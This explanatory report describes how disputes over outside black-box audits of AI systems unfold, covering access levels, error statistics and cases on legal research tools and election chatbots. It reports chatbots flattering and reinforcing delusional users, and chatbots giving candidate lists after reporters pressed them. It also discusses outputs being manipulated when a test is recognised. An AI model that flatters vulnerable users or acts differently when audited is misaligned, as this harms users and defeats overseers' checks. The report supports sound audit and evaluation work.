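# How disputes over outsider black-box audits of AI systems get settled

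## Outside audits, black-box access and the course of a dispute

An algorithm audit checks an automated system's behaviour against a law, the maker's own claims, or what the people it affects could reasonably expect. Wilson, a Northeastern University professor whose team does this work, writes on the web page *Algorithm Audits* that auditors check whether a system does what its maker says and look for hidden, possibly unintended faults, such as unfairness to one group. Auditors have examined facial recognition, social media feeds, software that screens tenants and job applicants and, more recently, chatbots. Developers, meaning the companies that make or sell these systems, often reject the results. The dispute that follows depends heavily on who did the test and what that person could see.

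### Internal, contracted and outside audits

A company's own staff run an internal audit of its product, while a contracted audit is run by someone else whom the developer or a customer pays. Wilson's team ran a contracted audit of pymetrics, a startup that screens job candidates for employers, in the summer of 2020. The company paid the university under a research contract and handed over source code, documentation and representative datasets. It did not know in advance which tests the team planned, and the team kept the right to publish.

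An outside auditor is any person or group that tests an AI system without employment, funding or inside access from its developer. Most are academics, journalists or campaign groups. The developer has no say in the test's design and may first hear of the test when a reporter asks for comment.

The literature calls these types first-, second- and third-party audits, but definitions of the third differ. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) requires that a third-party auditor have no contract with the developer. In *Outsider Oversight* (2022), Raji, Xu and colleagues also count as third-party a non-profit that Facebook engaged to assess its entry into Myanmar, and they note that tests by journalists, academics and non-profits are "not conventionally considered audits". *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) requires formal access to the system. In *Frontier AI Auditing*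 (2026), Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues go further for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and make "deep, secure access to non-public information" part of the definition. A developer can therefore say truthfully that an outside test "was not an audit", but this is a point about terminology and does not affect whether the finding is correct. Brundage and colleagues observe that most third-party assessments of AI still rely on public information and publicly available products.

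### What an auditor can see

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between kinds of access that are easiest to understand by comparison with a used car.

With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs to the system and record its outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal readings, which for a language model might be the probabilities it gave to each possible next word. White-box access lets the auditor inspect the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), watch its internal activity and train it further to see whether dormant abilities surface. Outside-the-box access covers source code, training data, documentation, details of how the developer deploys the system and the results of the developer's internal tests.

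The last kind of access, to documents, is separate from the other three. An auditor can have every document without access to the model, or have the model's weights without knowing how its developers tested it. Casper and colleagues think black-box access is insufficient for a rigorous audit, though that depends on what the audit is meant to prove.

Privileged data is the logs, records, internal test results and settings that only the developer, its customers or an authority can see. An outside auditor works without this data, but the developer can quote from it when responding to the audit.

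### How outsiders collect evidence

The cheapest way to question a chatbot in bulk is through its API, the interface programmers use to access a model. *‘The chatbots are not ready for primetime’* (Burke, 2024), an Associated Press report, describes a January 2024 meeting at Columbia University where a group of election officials and AI researchers used a custom-built tool to send the same voting questions to five models' APIs at once. Participants rated more than half of the answers inaccurate.

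For websites and apps, the Eticas Foundation's *Adversarial Algorithmic Auditing Guide* describes several other methods. Scraping means sending repeated queries to a site under different conditions and saving the results, by hand or with a script. Test accounts, or "sock puppets", imitate users with particular traits so that the auditor can compare what the system shows each one. Both methods can break a platform's terms of service or local law, and the developer may respond through its lawyers. Both can also mislead the auditor. A platform that detects a script may serve it content no real user would get, and a new account lacks the browsing history that shapes a real person's results.

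Volunteers get around that problem by donating records of their own use or putting the auditor's questions to the system themselves. In 2025 and 2026, users in six US swing states submitted nearly a thousand answers from ChatGPT and Google's AI search to the States United Democracy Center, a non-profit. According to CyberScoop, some of the Google accounts were in private browsing mode and others had a history of visits to election-sceptical websites. Volunteers' data comes closest to real experience, but Eticas notes that a representative sample of volunteers is hard to recruit.

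Some audits called "black-box" sent no queries. They used public records of what a system had already done, or of what later happened to the people it scored. Eticas audited VioGén this way, an algorithm Spanish authorities use to rate the danger facing a victim of gender-based violence and to set her protection measures. Eticas could not get the system's database, but it found a public record of homicide victims that overlapped with it, and a partner organisation interviewed women who had suffered such violence. Nobody can accuse this type of audit of using trick questions, since the cases are real. Its coverage is limited, however, because women who were killed are a small and extreme part of all the women VioGén has assessed.

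### Thresholds and the two kinds of error

Many of the systems in these disputes produce a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which it counts as a match, an alert or a high risk. As an invented example, suppose a benefits office scores 1,000 claimants from 0 to 100 for likely fraud, and 100 of them are committing fraud.

| | Threshold 50 | Threshold 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudsters the system flags | 80 | 50 |
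| Fraudsters it misses (false negatives) | 20 | 50 |
| Honest people it flags (false positives) | 180 | 45 |
| Honest people it clears | 720 | 855 |
| False positive rate | 180 of 900 = 20% | 45 of 900 = 5% |

A false positive is a person the system wrongly flags, and a false negative is one it should have flagged but did not. The false positive rate is the share of people without the condition (here, the honest claimants) whom the system flags. Raising the threshold from 50 to 80 cuts that rate to a quarter and lets 30 more fraudsters through, though the software is the same in both columns. An auditor who tests at 50 and a developer who recommends 80 can therefore each publish a correct number and contradict the other.

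The denominator matters just as much. At a threshold of 50, the system flags 260 people, and 180 of them (69%) are honest. "The system wrongly flags 20% of honest claimants" and "69% of the people it flags are honest" both describe the results in the left-hand column. An audit's finding therefore needs to state its denominator along with its number, so that others can check it.

Chatbots usually give no score, but audits of them still have a less visible cut-off, the rule a grader uses to call an answer wrong. In tests of frontier models for dangerous capabilities, "false negative" and "false positive" describe mistakes by the evaluators. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) defines a false negative as an existing dangerous capability that evaluators fail to detect, and a false positive as one that they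 overestimate.

### Why the API and the chatbot can disagree

A consumer chatbot is a model with layers of software around it. The developer adds hidden instructions, known as a system prompt, to the start of each conversation. It may also filter inputs and outputs, let the model search the web, supply saved information about the user, and route easy questions to a cheaper version. A request through the API may skip most of these layers, and the programmer who sends it chooses settings that a chatbot user never sees.

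A reporter at the non-profit news outlet Proof News asked Anthropic's model Claude whether climate change is a hoax. Through the API, Claude replied that there were reasonable arguments on several sides, while the chatbot at claude.ai firmly rejected the idea. Proof News' *The Multiple Faces of Claude AI* also reports that Anthropic and Meta had both told the outlet that their chatbots' election safeguards did not extend to their APIs.

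The consumer product is not always better behaved than the API. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent identical questions to seven systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google through both the API and the chatbot interface. Accuracy was on average 3.4 percentage points higher through the API. When they added leaked or publicly circulated system prompts to the API requests, the average size of the gap, regardless of direction, went from 6.5 points to 6.4. They could not confirm that both routes led to exactly the same version of each model.

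In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to harm, namely how ChatGPT responds over 20 turns to a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. Research assistants pasted the simulated user's messages into the chat window by hand, and the team ran the same scenarios through the API. The older model, GPT-4o, showed nearly twice as much bad behaviour, such as flattery and reinforcement of delusions, through the API as in the chat window. With GPT-5, the chat window was somewhat worse. So a developer who points out that an auditor used the API raises a fair doubt about the audit's figure, but doesn't show that the true figure is lower.

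### The course of a dispute

Disputes over outside audits tend to go through the same stages: a test, notice to the developer, publication, the developer's rebuttal, the auditor's reply, a retest or reanalysis, and an outcome. Not every dispute reaches the last stage. A small dispute from the 2026 US midterm elections illustrates the early ones. McQue (2026) reported it for the broadcaster NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, and Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarised the story.

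The non-profit Innovating for the Public Good had the consulting firm Dewey Square Group ask seven chatbots real voters' questions. In October, 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics were wrong or out of date, and 5.9% of answers contained errors that could mislead a voter, for instance about a deadline. NPR ran a smaller test, in which reporters posed as three invented New York voters and asked five chatbots whom to vote for. All five declined at first, but four produced lists of candidates after two or three prompts, in which the reporters often said they were in a hurry.

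NPR then asked the companies for comment. This is partly a matter of fairness, and Brundage and colleagues want audits to give companies a structured chance to correct factual errors without influencing the conclusions. Asking for comment also gives a developer time to change the system before anyone can repeat the test, which is one reason for an auditor to save every output first.

The developers' rebuttals appeared in the story itself. OpenAI objected that the experiment set out to elicit a particular response and did not represent how most voters use ChatGPT. Anthropic pointed out that part of the non-profit's research went through the API, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. It had since updated Claude's instructions, and it cited its own usage data, in which requests for advice on whom or what to vote for made up about 0.01% of US conversations with Claude. Microsoft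 said it had improved its Copilot chatbot's answers.

An objection may apply to some findings and not others. OpenAI's complaint fits NPR's persistent reporters far better than the non-profit's ordinary voter questions. The 0.01% figure also covers only requests for voting advice. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), the source of that figure, reports that 0.51% of conversations are about elections or voting in general, about fifty times as many. Any of those could include a wrong registration deadline.

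The non-profit replied that it had compared Claude's API and web answers internally and found them comparable. That comparison would amount to a retest if the non-profit published it. A retest is a new test that changes the feature the rebuttal objected to, and either side or a third party can run one. A reanalysis is a new calculation on the data from the first audit. It requires the auditor's files but not access to the system, so it can still be done after the system has changed or disappeared.

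Chatbots change quickly enough to affect audits. Kirgis and colleagues tested one API endpoint twice, two months apart, and found that its behaviour had reversed. States United's *AI and Elections* records that Google's AI search began to replace written summaries with lists of links around 2 February 2026, in the middle of the study.

Raji and colleagues credit outside scrutiny with voluntary moratoriums, successful lawsuits, congressional hearings and the recall or redesign of some systems. Developers can respond to the same test in opposite ways. After the 2024 Columbia workshop, a Meta spokesman called the findings "meaningless" because API queries do not exactly mirror what a person sees in a chatbot. Anthropic conceded that its model lacked current election information and announced a fix.

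Most rebuttals draw on six objections. Once the audit's own numbers hold up, it makes sense to check them in this order:

- Wrong product: the auditor tested the API, or another model, and people use something else.
- Wrong settings: the threshold, version or instructions were not the ones the developer recommends.
- Unrealistic use: real users would not ask such questions or press so hard.
- Wrong measure: a different and fairer statistic gives a different result.
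- Missing data: the developer's own records show the problem to be rare or absent.
- Outdated result: the developer has changed the system since the test.

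## Establish what the audit's numbers can prove

Before anyone can judge a developer's objection, they need to know exactly what the audit found. A headline such as "chatbot fails 30% of the time" could mean that 30% of its answers were bad, that 30% of the questions produced a bad answer at least once, or that 30% of users got one. So the first step is to write the finding down as a claim that a stranger could check. For an invented audit of a health chatbot, it might read:

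> Two nurses graded the chatbot's advice as unsafe in 300 of 1,000 answers. The answers came from 40 scenarios, each sent 25 times through the chatbot's public website, without an account, from 3 to 7 March.

This wording specifies the product, how it was accessed, the dates, what counted as a failure, the number of failures, the denominator and the number of repeats. It is worth asking the auditor for any missing detail before arguing about anything else.

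Developers leave out such details too. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, discusses the model card (a developer's published summary of a model and its tests) for Anthropic's Claude 2. The card reports harmful answers to four of 328 prompts. But Anthropic sampled five answers per prompt, or 1,640 answers, and the card does not say how many of those were harmful. A reader can calculate the share of prompts that produced harmful answers but not the share of answers that were harmful, even though answers are what users receive. Kaur also counts a hundred probing messages from an expert as one trial when each message is adapted to the last reply.

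### Six claims and the evidence they need

The table ranks six claims that audits commonly lead to, roughly from the least demanding to the most.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Is black-box access enough? |
|---|---|---|
| The system can fail in this way | One saved output, preferably reproduced | Yes |
| It fails at a given rate on this test set | Every output, the grading rule and a margin of error | Yes |
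| It fails at a given rate in real use | A sample of real use, or the test rate plus the share of such inputs in all use | Rarely |
| One group or product fares worse than another | The same test on both, with enough cases in each | Usually, for a difference on the test |
| A named cause explains the failure | Control over the suspected cause, or a view of it | Only if the cause is in the input |
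| The developer knew | Dated internal documents or messages | No |

The order is approximate. Comparing two products on one test set, for instance, is often easier than estimating a rate in real use.

### One failure, or none

Casper and colleagues write that black-box methods "can only show the existence of failures", which they consider a weakness. In a dispute, showing that a failure exists may be enough for the auditor. If a company has promised that its chatbot never recommends a dose of a prescription drug, one reproduced answer recommending a dose disproves that claim, however rare such answers are.

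A test with no failures proves much less, since it only puts an upper limit on the failure rate. By the rule of three, after *n* independent tries without a failure, the true rate is below about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. Kaur calculates that after 520 prompts without a failure, the rate could still be as high as 0.57%, or one in 174. If the true rate were one in 1,000, a test of that size would find no failures 59% of the time. To get that chance below 5%, an auditor would need about 3,000 prompts, or about 30,000 if the true rate were one in 10,000.

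This applies when a developer answers that its engineers tried the prompt and could not reproduce the problem. Twenty clean tries are compatible with a failure rate as high as 14%. If the auditor correctly reported a 10% failure rate, the engineers had a one-in-eight chance of seeing no failures in those twenty tries. But Kaur finds that a few hundred clean prompts are good evidence of safety for a harm that would turn up in one answer out of a hundred.

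### The margin of error on a test set

In the invented audit, 300 failures in 1,000 answers is a rate of 30%, but a second batch of 1,000 would give a slightly different figure. The standard error is the typical distance between a sample's result and the true value. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula for a pass-or-fail test with rate *p* and *n* independent answers:

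standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) = √(0.3 × 0.7/1,000) = 1.4 percentage points

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of error of about 3 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval is 27% to 33%. If many auditors ran the same kind of test and calculated their intervals this way, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

However, the audit's 1,000 answers are not independent, because they come from 40 scenarios, each run 25 times. A chatbot that mishandles one description of chest pain will probably mishandle it on the next try, so the twenty-fifth answer to a scenario adds very little information. The intra-class correlation, written ρ, measures how much answers to the same scenario resemble each other. A ρ of 0 means they are no more alike than answers to different scenarios, and a ρ of 1 means every scenario either always fails or always passes.

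The design effect is the factor by which this resemblance inflates the variance, which is the square of the standard error. With *m* answers per scenario and a correlation of 0.6:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ = 1 + (25 − 1) × 0.6 = 15.4

Dividing 1,000 by 15.4 gives an effective sample size of about 65, meaning the 1,000 answers carry about as much information as 65 independent ones. Using 65 instead of 1,000 in the first formula gives a margin of about 11 points, so the interval runs from 19% to 41%.

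More repeats hardly help. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) points out that the effective sample can never exceed 1/ρ answers per question, however often anyone asks it. With a correlation of 0.6, the limit is 1.67. The same 1,000 answers spread over more scenarios would have told the auditor far more:

| Design, with ρ = 0.6 | Answers | Effective answers | 95% margin |
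|---|---|---|---|
| 40 scenarios, once each | 40 | 40 | 14 points |
| 40 scenarios, 25 times each | 1,000 | 65 | 11 points |
| 40 scenarios, 1,000 times each | 40,000 | 67 | 11 points |
| 200 scenarios, 5 times each | 1,000 | 294 | 5 points |
| 1,000 scenarios, once each | 1,000 | 1,000 | 3 points |

A correlation of 0.6 is realistic. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, gave 16 models 99 programming problems five times each and measured correlations from 0.59 to 0.95. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on 80% of the problems. But the correlation depends on the task. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models mention in their answers, measured a correlation of 0.258, so its 2,400 answers held about as much information as 407 independent ones. At that correlation, the invented audit's margin would be just under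 8 points. An auditor with repeated answers can estimate the correlation from the data, and so can a critic if the auditor publishes every answer.

The correction applies to developers' figures too. When Miller, who works at Anthropic, applied it to Anthropic models' results on a reading test with several questions per passage, the standard error tripled. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns that the standard formulas become unreliable below a few hundred data points, so even the corrected margin is rough for an audit with only 40 scenarios.

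Whether 11 points is the right margin depends on the claim. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes accuracy on the fixed questions of a test from accuracy on the wider universe of similar questions. If the auditor claims only that the chatbot fails about 30% of the time on these 40 scenarios, the choice of scenarios adds no uncertainty. The remaining uncertainty comes from the chatbot's inconsistency on a given scenario, which repeats do reduce. The margin is then 1.96 × √(0.21 × (1 − 0.6)/1,000), or 1.8 points.

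So the naive uncertainty of 3 points is too small for a claim about medical emergencies in general and too large for a claim about only the 40 scenarios tested. Zhou and colleagues found the same in their data, where the naive figure was off by a factor of about two in each direction. A developer can fairly say that 40 scenarios are too few to estimate the general failure rate precisely, but that objection doesn't weaken the result for those 40.

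These margins don't cover some errors. The 11-point margin holds only if the auditor drew the scenarios more or less at random from the wider set of possible scenarios, but auditors usually write or pick them. The grading must also be correct. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported that clinicians who graded chatbot answers about mental health agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

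### From the test set to real use

Suppose that one in every 1,000 conversations with the health chatbot resembles the audit's scenarios, and that the other 999 never go wrong in this way. Then the rate in all use is:

0.30 × 0.001 = 0.0003, or 3 conversations in 10,000

An auditor who reports that 30% of test prompts fail and a developer who replies that 3 in 10,000 conversations fail can both be right. The auditor's figure estimates the risk to someone who asks questions like those in the test. The developer's figure averages the risk over all conversations, including those with people who wanted a recipe or help with an email. Even at the developer's rate, a system that handles ten million conversations a day would fail in 3,000 of them.

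Outsiders can seldom do this multiplication reliably. They normally can't see what share of all use such prompts make up, and real questions of the same type may be easier or harder than the auditor's. Kaur shows that a clean result on one set of prompts puts no limit on failures in a different set, unless something links the two. The link to ordinary use looks weak for two widely used collections of harmful prompts, because their prompts were about three times as similar to each other as to 9,089 real user queries. The collections may still resemble what real attackers send, which Kaur could not check.

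OpenAI has published both kinds of number for one problem. In October 2025 it reported that an updated GPT-5 gave the desired response in 91% of more than 1,000 difficult test conversations about self-harm and suicide, up from 77%. It also estimated that 0.05% of all messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. Multiplying the 9% failure rate by 0.05% to get 45 bad responses per million messages would be a mistake, because OpenAI picked test conversations that were likely to go wrong and warned that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". For real traffic, it estimated that undesired responses fell by 65% but did not say how many remained.

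### Differences between groups and products

An auditor can test from outside whether one group fares worse than another, because the claim is about a system's outputs. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured how much inside access would add. They trained 1,650 small classifiers, programs that sort cases into two classes, each with a known gap between its average predictions for two groups, and simulated auditors with different resources. More queries cut the average error in the estimated gap by 0.04 to 0.10, provided the auditor's own analysis model was large enough, while seeing the classifier's internals cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. These were toy systems with five inputs, so the figures won't carry over to a chatbot, but the explanation probably will: the gap is a difference between two averages of outputs, which a black-box auditor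 can collect.

Outsiders may struggle to collect enough responses from the system. Charnock and colleagues note that limits on how many requests an evaluator may send can prevent statistically significant results.

An audit can measure a difference more precisely by giving both products the same scenarios, or by sending each scenario twice and changing only the patient's sex. If two products each have the 11-point margin from the invented audit and are tested on different scenarios, the margin on the difference between them is about 16 points. If they are tested on the same scenarios and tend to fail on the same ones, with a correlation of 0.5 between their scores, the margin falls to 11 points under Miller's formula for paired comparisons.

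An auditor who makes many comparisons will also find some differences by chance. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) raises this problem for any audit that checks several properties. Even if the system treats the groups identically, one in 20 comparisons will on average look significant at the 95% level. Auditors should therefore report how many comparisons they made.

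### Causes and what the developer knew

Black-box tests can identify a cause when it is part of the input. Cen and Alur's *AI Auditing and the Access Question* mentions a well-known experiment in which the economists Bertrand and Mullainathan sent invented résumés to human recruiters in response to job advertisements. Identical résumés got 50% more callbacks with a white-sounding name than with an African-American-sounding one. The name caused the difference, because nothing else varied. An auditor can run the same test on a hiring algorithm, but the result will not show whether the training data, a scoring rule or a later filter is responsible.

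Casper and colleagues give two reasons for this. An outsider cannot test the filters around a model separately from the model, and a language model's explanations of its answers tend not to match its actual reasoning. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), which deals with investigations after an incident, accordingly places less confidence in conclusions reached from outside.

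A black-box audit can detect a pattern in a system's output but miss the design choice behind it. Cen and Alur recount that around 2017 one of the formulas for Facebook's news feed gave emoji reactions five times the weight of a "like". The company's data scientists found that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation or toxic content. An outsider could have noticed that the feed was promoting angry posts, but the public learned about the weighting only from a whistleblower in 2021.

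The same documents showed what the company knew. A system's outputs can't prove knowledge or intent, and Cen and Alur point out that under much of US law, blame depends partly on intent. Internal test reports are the obvious evidence because they show what a developer found and how it responded. An outside auditor can add to this evidence by sending the developer a dated notice of the problem. The notice doesn't prove what the developer knew before receiving it, but the developer can't later deny having heard of the problem.

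### The argument over black-box access

Casper and colleagues make five criticisms of black-box audits. Two of them, about separate components and unreliable explanations, are discussed above. The other three are that auditors can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, that the choice of inputs can bias the result, and that the outputs give little help in fixing the system.

Cathy O'Neil, who audits algorithms for companies and regulators, rejected all five in *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a post on her blog, mathbabe. She accepts that black-box audits don't locate faults, but writes, "Audits are not supposed to identify where things go wrong". If a system treats Black patients badly, the auditor's job is to establish that, and engineers can look for the reason. She adds that an auditor paid to fix problems would have a conflict of interest. She also doesn't care how a system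 reasons, provided that it consistently passes a good set of tests for discrimination.

O'Neil is right about claims that harm occurs or that one group fares worse. Her answer on coverage is less useful to an outsider. She says she doesn't rely on invented inputs because she analyses all the historical data she can get on how a system treated real people. Companies hand over that data voluntarily or because a regulator insists. It lets her measure a rate in real use, which somebody who can only send queries usually can't do. *Fade to grey* (Le Merrer and Tredan, 2026) makes the related point that black-box access is more a constraint than a choice for an auditor facing another company's system.

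Casper and colleagues' case is strongest for claims about causes and claims that a failure does not exist. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) supports the second part with a mathematical result. If a system fails only in conditions that testers hardly ever sample, no black-box test can reliably tell it from a safe one, even if the tester adapts each query to the previous answers. These limits give a developer little help in disputing a damaging finding, because they mostly cause outsiders to miss failures. A recorded failure is still real, though a biased choice of inputs can distort a failure rate.

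Both O'Neil's tests and an outsider's queries also depend on the developer not manipulating the outputs. Le Merrer and Tredan compare the risk to the "Dieselgate" scandal, in which cars lowered their emissions when they detected a test. Goyal and colleagues simulated a developer who sometimes swapped the auditor's input for another and returned the classifier's answer to that. Auditors who saw only the final yes-or-no answers did no better than chance at detecting the swaps, however many queries they made. Auditors with access to the classifier's internals did better. So a clean result from an outside audit deserves less trust when the developer could recognise the test.

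Cen and Alur stand between the two camps. They regard black-box access as the minimum for any audit because it yields evidence about the system people actually use. They want a hypothesis test to determine what else the auditor needs. The auditor starts from a presumption, the null hypothesis, and gives it up only if the evidence against it is strong enough. Before looking at the results, the auditor also sets a tolerance and states a model. The tolerance is the acceptable chance of rejecting the presumption when it is true, and the model is the set of assumptions about how the evidence came about.

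The legal presumption decides who has to prove what. Suppose a rule allows the health chatbot to give unsafe answers in at most 25% of emergencies like those in the audit. The naive interval, 27% to 33%, is entirely above that limit and would put the chatbot in breach. The corrected interval, 19% to 41%, includes the limit, so the auditor has not proved a breach if the law presumes that the chatbot complies, and the developer has not proved compliance if the law presumes that it doesn't.

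This approach suits any claim that both sides can write as a limit on outputs, such as a failure rate or a gap between groups. It extends to real use only if somebody can supply the mix of real inputs, and it cannot establish intent. New York City's law on hiring algorithms, in force since 2023, requires yearly bias audits. The city's rules require enough data to make the results "statistically significant", but do not specify which presumption the auditor is testing. A significance test can reject a presumption but can never confirm one, so an auditor who presumes that a fair tool is fair could collect data forever without meeting the requirement. Cen and Alur observe that if the presumption favours the employer, the employer has an incentive to hand over as little data as possible.

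## Check whether the right product was tested

A developer who objects that an audit tested the wrong product can be right even if every number in the audit is correct, because one product's failure rate may not hold for another. This objection is one of the easiest to settle, since someone can ask the product the developer names the same questions. Auditors did this in two disputes in 2024, one about legal research tools and one about election advice. In a third dispute, over the 2026 US midterms, the auditor said only that it had made the comparison internally.

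### Stanford's test of legal research tools

In late 2023 and early 2024, LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which dominate legal research in the US, launched AI tools that answer lawyers' questions. The tools use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Software searches a legal database for relevant documents and passes them to a language model, which writes the answer. Both companies presented RAG as a remedy for hallucination, the tendency of language models to make things up. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and a Thomson Reuters executive said RAG reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero".

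*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024), a Stanford-led study, tested these promises with 202 legal questions. Eighty were general research questions, including some from bar exam preparation, and 70 depended on a particular court or a recent change in the law. Another 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise. The team preregistered the study on 22 March 2024, depositing the questions with an outside registry before putting them to the tools, although it had already tried one of the tools. It therefore could not keep only the questions the tools answered badly. Team members then pasted each question into the products' own chat windows, as a lawyer would.

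The team counted an answer as a hallucination if it was incorrect or "misgrounded", meaning it cited a source that did not support it. An answer counted as accurate if it was correct and had a valid source for its main points. Refusals and correct answers without sources counted as incomplete. Three people graded the answers. A fourth, who had not seen their grades, regraded a sample of 48 and agreed with them 85% of the time.

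The first results covered LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI. Each hallucinated on more than 17% of the questions. But Lexis+ AI answered 65% accurately, while Ask Practical Law AI answered 18% accurately.

Thomson Reuters replied that the team had used the wrong tool. Ask Practical Law AI searches only Practical Law, a collection of guides, templates and checklists, but many of the questions were about court decisions. The company's statement, which Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* printed in full, called another product, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, "the right tool for this work".

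The legal technology site LawNext largely agreed. It pointed out that the "nearly zero" promise, which the paper quoted twice, was about the Westlaw tool that the team had not tested. It also reported a small experiment by Greg Lambert, who works at a law firm. One of the paper's example questions was why Justice Ginsburg dissented in the case that legalised same-sex marriage across the US. She did not dissent, but Ask Practical Law AI had accepted the premise and given a false explanation. Lambert put the question to the Westlaw tool, which corrected the premise.

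So the objection was sound about the comparison between the two companies and the "nearly zero" promise. It was weaker against the finding about Ask Practical Law AI itself, because Thomson Reuters had also advertised that tool as one lawyers could trust and marketed the Practical Law database for general legal research.

The team also had a good reason for testing a substitute. It had asked Thomson Reuters for the Westlaw tool three times, and the company had refused each time. Daniel Ho, a co-author, told LawNext that this illustrated the lack of transparency the study criticized. A developer that refuses access has less standing to complain about the choice of product, but the results for Practical Law still don't apply to Westlaw. An auditor who is refused access can still publish results for a substitute, as long as the finding names the product tested and not just the company.

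### What the retest of Westlaw found

Thomson Reuters granted access after the first results came out. The team ran its questions through AI-Assisted Research from 23 to 27 May, and Stanford had updated its public summary by 30 May. Preregistration also helped, because nobody could accuse the team of writing new questions to make Westlaw fail.

| Tool | Accurate | Hallucinated | Incomplete | Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers |
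|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 17% | 18% | 21% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 17% | 62% | about 45% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 33% | 25% | 44% |

The last column is a calculation from the others. (The accuracy figure for Ask Practical Law AI rose slightly when the team rechecked its grades, and Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial*, the university's summary, puts Westlaw's hallucination rate at just over 34%.)

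Thomson Reuters was right that its Westlaw tool suited these questions better. The tool gave twice as many accurate answers as the product the company had called unsuitable, and far fewer incomplete ones. But it also hallucinated nearly twice as often. The last column suggests that this was because it gave more complete answers, since about 45% of each tool's complete answers were hallucinations. This comparison is rough because the two tools completed different sets of questions.

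Chance doesn't explain the 16-point gap between Westlaw and Lexis+ AI, since the 95% margin on that gap is about 8 points with 202 questions asked once each. Answer length may explain part of it, because Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, and a longer answer has more statements that can be wrong. A lawyer who uses Westlaw still has to deal with those errors.

Lambert's experiment looks less informative after the retest. His result was correct, and it showed that one example in the paper did not apply to Westlaw. But the tools handled false-premise questions best, and one good answer to such a question did not show how Westlaw would do on the other 201.

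Thomson Reuters did not accept the new figure. In June 2024 it told Artificial Lawyer that its own tests showed about 90% accuracy on the types of question its customers ask. It said that two lawyers graded each answer and a more senior one settled disagreements. It also said that it used "hallucination" only for fabrications, which it rarely saw. These objections concern realistic use, the choice of measure and unpublished data, and each needs its own check. Thomson Reuters no longer objected that the wrong product had been tested. When Artificial Lawyer asked how the tool related to CoCounsel, an AI product that Thomson Reuters had acquired with the company Casetext, it said that customers who wanted AI research on case law now had to use AI-Assisted Research, which left no better candidate to test.

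LexisNexis could not make this objection because the study had included its flagship product from the start. Instead, it said that its own analysis showed a much lower rate and that it had since released a newer version. The *Journal of Empirical Legal Studies* published the study in 2025.

### Election questions through the API and in the chatbot

An election workshop at Columbia University in January 2024 led to a similar dispute with a less one-sided result. The AI Democracy Projects, a collaboration between Proof News and a laboratory at the Institute for Advanced Study, organised the workshop, where officials and researchers rated answers from five models. According to Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*, they rated each model's answers to 26 questions, 130 answers in all, and a majority of the raters judged 51% of the answers inaccurate. One answer from Meta's Llama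 2 stated that Californians could vote by text message, and none of the models' answers correctly stated that Texas bans campaign hats at the polls.

The organisers used APIs so that a whole team could see and rate the same answers at once. Proof News' *How We Tested Leading AI Models Performance on Election Queries* lists the exact version of each model and how the software accessed it. The software accessed GPT-4 and Claude through their developers' own APIs, but used outside hosting services for Llama 2, Gemini and Mixtral, a model from the French company Mistral. The organisers warned in their article that consumer chatbots might perform better or worse.

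Meta had the most specific objection. Its spokesman called the findings "meaningless" and said that Llama 2 was a model for software developers, while the public would use Meta AI. Meta had put the same prompts to Meta AI, and most of the answers directed users to official sources. Google said its API might behave differently from its chatbot. Anthropic said it was introducing a pop-up that would send voters to the website TurboVote, but that the pop-up would not appear through the API.

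Proof News reasonably replied that voters also use these models in other companies' apps, often without knowing it. At least two public chatbot services, Perplexity Labs and Poe, used Llama 2. Meta's spokesman pointed to a guide that makes those companies responsible for assessing the risks of their own applications, but the guide did not mention elections.

Still, this argument was about who might see the bad answers. To find out whether the consumer products gave them too, reporters put six of the questions to the free versions of four chatbots and published the results in Proof News' *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises*.

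| Chatbot | What it did with the six questions |
|---|---|
| Meta AI | Linked to a federal government website every time |
| Gemini | Suggested a Google search every time |
| ChatGPT | Gave some better answers than the API had, but never linked to the site OpenAI had promised |
| Claude | Gave some better answers than the API had, but never linked to the site Anthropic had promised |

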